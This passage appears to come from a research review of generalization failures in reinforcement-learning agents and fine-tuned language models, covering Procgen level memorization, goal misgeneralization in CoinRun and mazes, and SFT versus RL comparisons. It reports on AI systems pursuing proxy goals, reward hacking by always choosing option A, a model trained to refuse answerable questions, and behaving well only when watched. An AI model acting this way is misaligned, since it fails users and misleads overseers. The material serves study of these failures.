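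They found signs of this in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels scored 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. When both agents succeeded on one of the 500 levels, the agent trained on those levels was about five steps faster on average, in episodes of roughly 45 to 50 steps, though the difference varied a lot between levels.

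If agents recognize levels, the current level should be predictable from their representations. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* tested this with a linear probe on PPO agents in all 16 Procgen games. From the representation of a single screen, the probe identified the correct level out of 200 in 49% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and training methods, agents whose representations contained more information about the level tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

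The paper traces part of this information to learning to predict returns. PPO trains a network to estimate each state's *value*, the return the agent can expect from there, and the policy and the value estimate usually share a representation. Two levels can look alike at the start even though one has a much longer path to the goal. A network can predict both values exactly only if it can tell the levels apart, so training pushes information about the level into the shared representation, even when the best next action is the same in both.

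Choosing training levels differently can reduce how much the network encodes about which level it is in. When training favoured levels whose values the network predicted badly, the probe's accuracy fell to 34%, the gap shrank and scores on unseen levels improved. When training favoured levels that the probe identified poorly, its accuracy fell further, to 23%, and the gap shrank further, but training scores fell by enough to outweigh the benefit. In Maze, the probe's accuracy was above 80% with every method. Each maze has a unique layout, which an agent has to take in to find its way out.

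Adding new levels can also make recognition less useful, but generated levels can introduce a distribution shift of their own. The same paper describes cave levels in which moss marks the way to the goal and lava tends to lie elsewhere. Several existing methods generated extra levels that ignored this pattern. Agents trained with these methods did well on the generated levels but badly on the original ones, both training and test, so the gap between training and test performance was small. Generating levels with a model fitted to the original caves avoided most of this problem and gave 1.25 times the return of the next best method on unseen levels.

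### A bound based on level information

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a representation $Z$ reveals about the current training level $L$ by the mutual information

$$I(Z;L) = H(L) - H(L \mid Z).$$

Here $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the level before one sees the representation, and $H(L \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 200 equally common levels, $H(L) = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A representation that always identifies the level carries the maximum of 5.3 nats of information about it. One that narrows the 200 levels to about 74 equally likely ones carries 1 nat, because $\ln(200/74) \approx 1$.

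They state the following bound on the gap in expected return between the training levels and all levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2\, I(Z;L)}{|L|}}.$$

$|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a number such that every expected return lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In a game that pays either 0 or 10, one can subtract 5 from every return without changing the gap, so $D = 10$. With 200 training levels and the maximum of 5.3 nats, the bound is

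$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100 \times 5.3}{200}} \approx 2.3,$$

and with 1 nat it is 1. With no level information it is zero.

However, the bound does not hold in this form. Suppose a treasure is on the left in half of all levels and on the right in the other half, and nothing on the screen shows which side it is on. In two of three training levels, it happens to be on the left. An agent that always goes left succeeds in two thirds of its training levels but only half of all levels, a gap of one sixth. Its representation can be identical in every level, so $I(Z;L) = 0$ and the gap should be zero according to the bound.

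Garcin and colleagues derive their bound from a theorem by Bertran and colleagues, which uses the information the learned policy carries about the whole set of training levels. The theorem averages over all the sets the agent might have received. In the treasure game this information is not zero, because a different set would have produced an agent that goes right. It can also exceed 5.3 nats, since a network's weights can store something about each of the 200 levels. Garcin and colleagues replace it with information about the current level, which makes the bound easy to calculate but removes the guarantee.

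Two measured gaps exceed the formula's maximum. The reward in Heist is 0 or 10, and Keshari's agents trained on 200 levels, so their gap should have been at most 2.3, but it was 3.94. For the small CoinRun network trained on 500 levels, the maximum is 16 percentage points, but Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of 27.

Even a correct bound would only limit the size of the gap, not explain its cause. If the gap is 0.5, it can stay there when the bound drops from 2.3 to 1. An agent may also recognize every level by its background without using this to choose actions, just as other networks retain features they don't use. If a change in training lowers both the level information and the gap, it may have lowered the gap in some other way. Testing whether level information causes the gap requires experiments that change the representation.

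### Separate actor and critic representations

Garcin and colleagues made such a change by splitting the agent's network into one for the *actor*, which chooses actions, and one for the *critic*, which estimates values. In this separated design each has its own representation, whereas in a shared design both use the same one.

They use an assembly line to explain why the actor and the critic need different information. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. A level is a particular sequence of parts with particular specifications. The actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The critic needs to know how many parts remain, because the expected return depends on that number, which differs between levels. A good critic therefore needs more information about the level than a good actor does.

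Even an ideal actor's representation can contain some information about the level, so such information is not always a sign of overfitting. Suppose 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, and the representation records only "accept" or "reject". A rejection makes the second level more likely. On average, one decision provides about 0.10 of the 0.69 nats needed to tell the two levels apart.

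In Procgen, separating the two parts of PPO had the following effects on the information in their representations, relative to the shared design:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The current training level | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are successive | −96% | +324% |

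The first row fits the assembly line. A shared representation kept 65% of the level information that Garcin and colleagues could measure in the screens. With separate representations, the actor kept 52% and the critic 88%. Separated agents also scored higher on both training and unseen levels. Their larger number of parameters does not explain the higher scores, since they also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

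The second row is harder to explain because the separated actor never trained on values, yet its representation contained more information about them. Garcin and colleagues found that the screens had become more informative about value, while the actor extracted about the same share of that information as before (90% compared with 89%). They attribute this to the critic's estimates, which determine which actions count as better than expected and so steer the actor towards states from which the critic can learn. Changing the critic's representation therefore changed the distribution of the training data, even though the two networks shared no weights.

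### Does level information cause the gap?

When PPO's actor and critic were separated, the actor lost some level information and the agent improved, as one would expect if level information harmed performance on unseen levels. But separation also changed the number of passes through each batch of data, from three for the shared network to one for the actor and nine for the critic. Fewer passes could by themselves make an actor less likely to memorize its levels.

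Other results from Garcin and colleagues count against a simple causal link. They also studied phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that alternates between improving the policy and training on values with much larger batches. Separating actor and critic in PPG *raised* the share of level information in the actor from 70% to 76%. PPG still did considerably better than shared PPO.

They then added various extra training objectives to the actors:

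| Addition to the separated actor | Level information kept | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an objective that separates states by value | 52% → 85% | Generally worse |
| PPO with randomly altered screens | 52% → 54% | Better |
| PPG with an objective that predicts how good each action is | 76% → 63% | No noticeable change |

Only the first of these results supports the idea that level information is harmful, and the objective used there also changed the other kinds of information in the representation. Altering the screens improved scores with hardly any change in level information. In PPG, removing a substantial part of that information made no noticeable difference. The information estimates are also uncertain, because the method compares distances between only 4,096 screens per agent and sometimes underestimates how much information the raw images contain.

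Garcin and colleagues propose that it matters more whether an actor learns features that hold across levels. They divide the information that a representation contains about some quantity $Y$, such as value, into two parts:

$$I(Z;Y) = \underbrace{I(Z;Y \mid L)}_{\text{holds within every level}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid Y)}_{\text{specific to levels}}.$$

On the assembly line, an actor could learn that more remaining parts mean a higher value, which is true in every level. It could also learn that the level with the triangle has a high value, which doesn't help in other levels. Both would count as information about value.

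An experiment with PPG is consistent with this. Training the actor on values more often increased how much information it encoded about training levels, but its scores improved only when this training used large batches from many different situations. Varied batches should favour features that apply across levels, but the experiment did not measure those features separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

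A more direct test would be to remove the directions in a trained actor's representation that reveal the level, then measure its return on unseen levels, much as amnesic probing does for language models. The test would suit a game such as Bigfish, where some levels are recognizable by a background irrelevant to the task. In Maze, removing the information that identifies the level would also remove the layout that the agent needs to find its way.

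## Failures in which the model stays competent

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still plays well but pursues the wrong goal, from capability generalization failures, in which it no longer plays well.

A CoinRun agent can fail with or without losing its ability to play. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the screen's contrast, which leaves the agent unable to play properly. If they move the coin instead, the agent still jumps over gaps and avoids enemies, but runs past the coin to the wall at the end of the level.

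A model that stays competent when it misgeneralizes can do worse than one that loses its capabilities. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres, which it learned to do by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more points, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

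### The coin and the wall

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so training rewards "get the coin" and "run to the right" equally. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, regardless of the random seed used in training.

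The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent on its way to the wall often runs into the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that, even if they had only seen it at the end of the level during training. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that a standard agent got the moved coin only 3.63% more often than a baseline. Another agent, which kept learning on the test levels without reward information, got the coin 71.70% of the time, 16.20% above the baseline, so the baseline itself must be above 50%.

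When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. This is surprising because an agent loses so little reward by ignoring the coin in those levels. If it misses the coin in 40% of them, for example, it loses only 0.8% of its total reward. But in a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is still 2,000 levels in which running to the right can fail.

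Another kind of variety in training worked less well. In a maze game, agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

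Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not at test. They expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

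### What the actor and the critic learned

In ordinary levels, "run to the right" and "run to the wall" describe the same behaviour. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

The critic's value estimates for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall rather than the coin. The critic guides the actor only during training, so nothing made the actor stop at the wall afterwards. Langosco and colleagues point out that even a critic with the correct values might not produce an actor with the right goal.

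### When behaviour justifies speaking of a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. According to one, the system is an agent that tries to maximize some reward function $R$. According to the other, it is a device that follows a fixed policy $d$ without aiming at anything. The probabilities of the trajectory under the two explanations are

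$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ says how plausible each reward function or policy is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. They calculated both for a small grid in which the possible goals were the individual squares. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation:

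| Behaviour at test | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The method works here because the list of possible goals is short. In larger environments, it is hard to say which goals are plausible, and the sums become too long to compute. The result also depends on which goals are listed, since any behaviour can look like the pursuit of a goal if the list includes "follow exactly this path". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such scores only show how well a formal model fits a system.

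Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, which also covers systems trained without rewards. In their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the model as performing some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the model still be capable of the *intended* task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform that task well.

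One example from Shah and colleagues involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user answered. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering.

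One could equally call this a habit copied from the sample dialogues, and calling it a "goal" adds little to that description. The term is more useful in CoinRun, where the goal "run to the right" predicts what the agent will do in levels with new arrangements of gaps and enemies.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests such predictions by scoring agents on the suspected proxy goal, which it never uses for training, to check that low rewards don't simply reflect incompetence. In the relevant levels of its keys-and-chests game, an agent can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent overvalues collecting them.

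Another check is whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them first one shape and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which object it reached first. If the agent has stable preferences, a single score $s$ for each object should predict its choices:

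$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Nothing in training required this consistency, so the result supports saying that the agents have goals, in a modest sense. However, a network that simply moves towards whatever looks most like its training object would also rank objects consistently. Agents trained to find one object and then another kept some preference for the features of the first. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow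 gem over a red line 89% of the time.

A single goal may also be too simple to describe an agent's behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In some mazes it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. An agent that is mistaken about its surroundings can also take a detour that looks like the pursuit of a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses an agent's actions against both its internal beliefs and the true state of the environment.

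Plaut proposes a definition of alignment that doesn't refer to goals. He argues that an agent's true goal can't be observed directly and may not even be a coherent concept, and that people ultimately care about behaviour. By his definition, a system whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, legally or not, is aligned in a situation where it has no opportunity to break the law, or where it behaves well because people are watching. The remaining question is whether the good behaviour carries over to other situations, such as when nobody is watching.

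Researchers can test Plaut's definition directly, but a record of good and bad behaviour does not predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried. A hypothesis about the model's goal does make such predictions. With the permeable wall, "run to the right" and "run to the wall" predicted different behaviour, and only one prediction was correct. Plaut regards his definition as a complement to the usual one, because he sees a significant difference between a model that tries to be safe and fails and a model that does not try.

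### Why shift detectors missed the moved coin

Plaut's idea is that agents should ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This would prevent the mistake if the agent asked when it saw the misplaced coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using two CoinRun agents. One had trained on ordinary levels, and the other, the expert, had trained on levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent played 1,000 levels with a moved coin and let the expert choose the action whenever a detector raised an alarm.

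Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They mostly raised the alarm at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a standard method that measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. They applied it to the raw screen and to the agent's last hidden layer, but neither version clearly did better than asking for help with a fixed probability at every time step.

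Plaut describes a later version of the experiment in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. This time the two best methods were asking with a fixed probability at each time step and asking when even the most likely action had a low probability. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than a random decision at the start of each level.

The time-based rule works because failed attempts take longer. If the agent asks for help with probability $q$ at each step, the chance that it has asked within $t$ steps is $1 - (1-q)^t$. For $q = 0.005$, this is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, so requests for help concentrate in levels where it misses the coin.

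The rule detects only that the level is taking a long time, not that the distribution has shifted. Plaut notes that this is good enough in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, most of the help would come too late. He suspects that the other detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they are usually tested on. He calls all the methods moderately successful at best.

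### Goal misgeneralization in language models

Plaut also writes that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. The Gopher example, from one of the two papers he cites, contradicts this. He adds that he knows of no systematic study in language models, but recent work has begun to fill that gap.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a counterpart to CoinRun by turning mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. The same model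 trained on shuffled options got 82% right. Larger Qwen models trained on the biased questions mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. Another language model judged that 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers had correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the rate at 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were much lower after training on shuffled options (6% and 0%).

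These models have clearly kept some of their mathematical ability. It is more doubtful that "choose A" should be called a goal, since it is such a simple shortcut. In one test, Mishra and colleagues offered a small Qwen model a harmful option and an honest one. After the biased training, the model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B, so the model had no preference for harm.

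### Alice and Bob

Reinforcement learning can also make a model refuse questions that it can answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice questions and wrote answers for two characters, who each begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse.

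Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on equal numbers of answers from Alice and Bob. It then answered as each of them about half the time. Next they trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. These are averages over five runs:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
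| Answers as Alice | about 50% | about 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

The questions were identical under both labels, so harder questions did not cause the fall to zero. Training under label B instead reversed the effect, so that Bob took over and the model refused questions with label A.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$, where training changes only their weights:

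$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training, the whole mixture earns $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that score above the average gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose Alice is right 60% of the time under label A, while Bob refuses and scores 0. With equal weights, the average score is 0.3, so Alice's weight grows at a rate of $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.15$ and Bob's shrinks at the same rate. Alice's weight approaches 1, so accuracy should rise from 0.3 to 0.6 under label A and fall from 0.3 to 0 under label B.

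The accuracy in the table starts at 0.40 instead because Barzdukas and colleagues always took the model's most likely output, which magnifies small differences between the two names. When they sampled outputs at random in a preliminary test, accuracy under label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, matching the calculation. The original Gemma model had answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, so reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability the model already had.

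The set-up is artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues had taught the model to refuse before reinforcement learning began, the labels marked which set each question belonged to, and the names identified which policy was active. The result also held for three other models, and when the two sets were distinguished by kind of question instead of by label, but these versions also began with refusal training. The experiment shows that training can select between existing policies in this way, but not how often a naturally trained model contains policies that differ so sharply.

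The account also covers policies that earn the same reward in training. If two policies are equally good and better than the average, the one with the larger weight gains weight faster, so an early difference between them grows. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on ordinary CoinRun levels. But a CoinRun agent starts from random parameters and has no ready-made policies to choose between, so the account describes it at most loosely.

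### Lost, misread or unused information

Goal misgeneralization describes behaviour, so it can occur whether or not the representation contains the relevant information. In CoinRun, that information may be missing. Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with a moved coin to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. The helper given the screen image handed control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when the coin was out of view. The helper given only the agent's last hidden layer did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent the coin at all. This would be information loss, but only about the coin, since the agent still has the information it needs to run and jump.

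The evidence is indirect. Watching for ledges worked so well that the second helper may not have needed the coin. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment collected the coin more often than they would have if it had been invisible, which suggests that it influenced them somewhat. A linear probe for the coin's position would be a more direct test. The maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese must have represented the cheese in some form.

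The models that calculated the right number and then chose option A did not use information they had. This resembles misreading, except that the correct number was in text the models had already written, not just in their last hidden layer.

Alice and Bob fit neither description well. The model can evidently work out the answers, because it gives them when the question has label A, and the label never predicted which option was correct. Whether the model uses its knowledge depends on which character it answers as. One could test this by starting the trained model's reply to a label B question with "I am Bob". If it then answers correctly, neither its representation nor its final layer needs to change.

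## Fine-tuned language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of text from much of the public web. Few developers disclose exactly which texts they used, and a test question that looks new may have been among them word for word. As with CLIP, it is therefore hard to know what is out-of-distribution for the model. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, which researchers can inspect, so they usually call a test out-of-distribution if it differs from the fine-tuning data, regardless of what the pretraining data contained.

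By this standard, science questions are out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on mathematics, although it probably read plenty of science in pretraining. A low score on them can mean that the new skill did not transfer, or that fine-tuning damaged an ability the model already had, which is known as forgetting. Comparing that score with the model's score before fine-tuning helps to distinguish the two. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many comparisons of training methods measure whether old abilities survive rather than whether new ones transfer. Forgetting cannot be measured in full, because *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) notes that the set of earlier tasks is "vast or even unbounded".

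### Learning from examples and from checked answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT in many paper titles), the model learns to reproduce example answers. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^*$ is the example answer, the loss is $-\ln \pi(y^* \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning (RL) from checked answers, the model writes its own answers, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

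$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

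When a problem has several correct solutions but the training example shows only one, supervised fine-tuning makes the others less likely, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any solution that passes the check.

### A card game with new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two methods. In its card game, a model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states which rule applies. For the cards 1, 3, king and 6, a correct formula is $(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1)$ in training and $(6 \times (13 - 1)) \div 3$ in the test.

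Chu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to answer in the right format. They then continued training with one method or the other, using equal amounts of computation. They also tested a navigation task, where the model learned to give compass directions and then had to say "left" or "right", and a version of the card game with pictures of cards, where the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones.

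| Changed test | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Pictures of cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

The losses from supervised fine-tuning are clearer than the gains from reinforcement learning, at least in the card game, where 15% is still a poor result. The gain there also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. It was 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning also failed without supervised fine-tuning first, as the model produced long, rambling answers that earned no reward. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

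In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on correct answers to games in which face cards were worth 10, then told it that face cards were worth 5. It solved 0% of these games. When they graded its answers to the same kind of prompt by the old rule, it solved 68%, almost as many as on ordinary prompts (71%). The model was still good at the game it had learned but was ignoring the stated rule, much like the CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin. The rule had been the same in every training prompt, so the model could do well in training without reading it. Not every model failed this way. A Qwen model solved 23% of the games by the new rule and only 1% by the old one.

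If the constant rule was the problem, varying it during training should help. Lin and colleagues tried this, and also tried adding worked reasoning to the example answers. These are the Llama model's results:

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% |
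| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Varied rules fixed the first kind of failure but not the second, in which the model also had to calculate with larger numbers than the cards had in training. Worked reasoning helped with both. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore score from 0% to 89% on the original test by Chu and colleagues, depending on the training examples. The table does not show that reinforcement learning is worse, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, and because Lin and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best checkpoint for every method.

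### Comparing features across models

These experiments compare answers, not representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked inside the models. They trained two Qwen models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with each method, and tested them on mathematics and on other subjects:

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
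|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, science (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science (SciQ) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

Comparing the models' activations directly would be of little use, because fine-tuning can change what each number stands for. Shi and colleagues therefore used a *sparse crosscoder*, a small network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Let $a^{(i)}$ be the activations of model $i$ on a piece of text. The crosscoder computes the feature strengths $f$ from all the models together and then reconstructs each model's activations from them:

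$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}.$$

Its training penalizes reconstruction errors and also the use of many features at once. Each feature $k$ ends up with one output vector $d_k^{(i)}$ per model, and the length of this vector measures how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. For a fine-tuned model $T$ and the original model $O$, the feature's score is

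$$\frac{\|d_k^{(T)}\|}{\|d_k^{(O)}\| + \|d_k^{(T)}\|}.$$

A feature with length 4 in the fine-tuned model and length 1 in the original scores 0.8. A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is new in the fine-tuned model.

Most features scored about 0.5 under either training method. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, and others near 0 that the fine-tuned model had come to barely use. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. The features most specific to the supervised model appeared early in training and stayed, while those most specific to the reinforcement learning model kept changing until late in training. A crosscoder for all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did the comparison in a Llama model.

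This is weaker evidence than it looks that supervised fine-tuning ties representations to the training data, because the two models' training had only the problems in common. The supervised model copied solutions written by a larger model, while the other learned from its own attempts. The supervised model's learning rate was also 50 times higher, which could by itself create more new features and more forgetting. New features also aren't necessarily narrow.

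Shi and colleagues then looked for features that cause reinforcement learning's better results. For each of five tests outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right. They kept only the features that were much more active in the trained model on these questions for all five tests, which left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Accuracy on the collected questions fell by 14 to 46 percentage points when they set these features to zero in the trained models, and rose by 12 to 56 points when they set them to a high value in the original models.

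These numbers are less impressive than they look because of how the questions were selected. The trained model had answered all of them correctly and the original model none, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only lower the trained model's score and raise the original model's. If the original model guessed at random, it would gain 25 points on questions with four options. On PIQA, which was not used to choose the features, questions have two options, so guessing would gain 50 points, while amplifying the features gained 28 and 33. A stronger test would also change the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison, and report accuracy on all the questions, including those the original model had answered correctly.

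### Reinforcement learning as repair

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They repeated the card-game experiment and tested the model throughout supervised fine-tuning, not just at the end. The Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140, and then declined as fine-tuning continued. Its loss on fresh games with the old rule kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed this decline.

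They then started reinforcement learning from many of these checkpoints. It improved accuracy under the new rule only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and accuracy generally did not exceed the early peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores what supervised fine-tuning has damaged. They argue that it helped only in this range because the model solved roughly 40–80% of the training games there, which gave it both successes and failures to learn from.

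A Qwen model gave a similar but noisier result. At checkpoint 800, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, the same as at checkpoint 100. At checkpoint 1,500, reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy from 14.1% to 7.7%.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models on worked mathematics solutions and tested them on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as science, following instructions and safety:

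| Model | Best checkpoint | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

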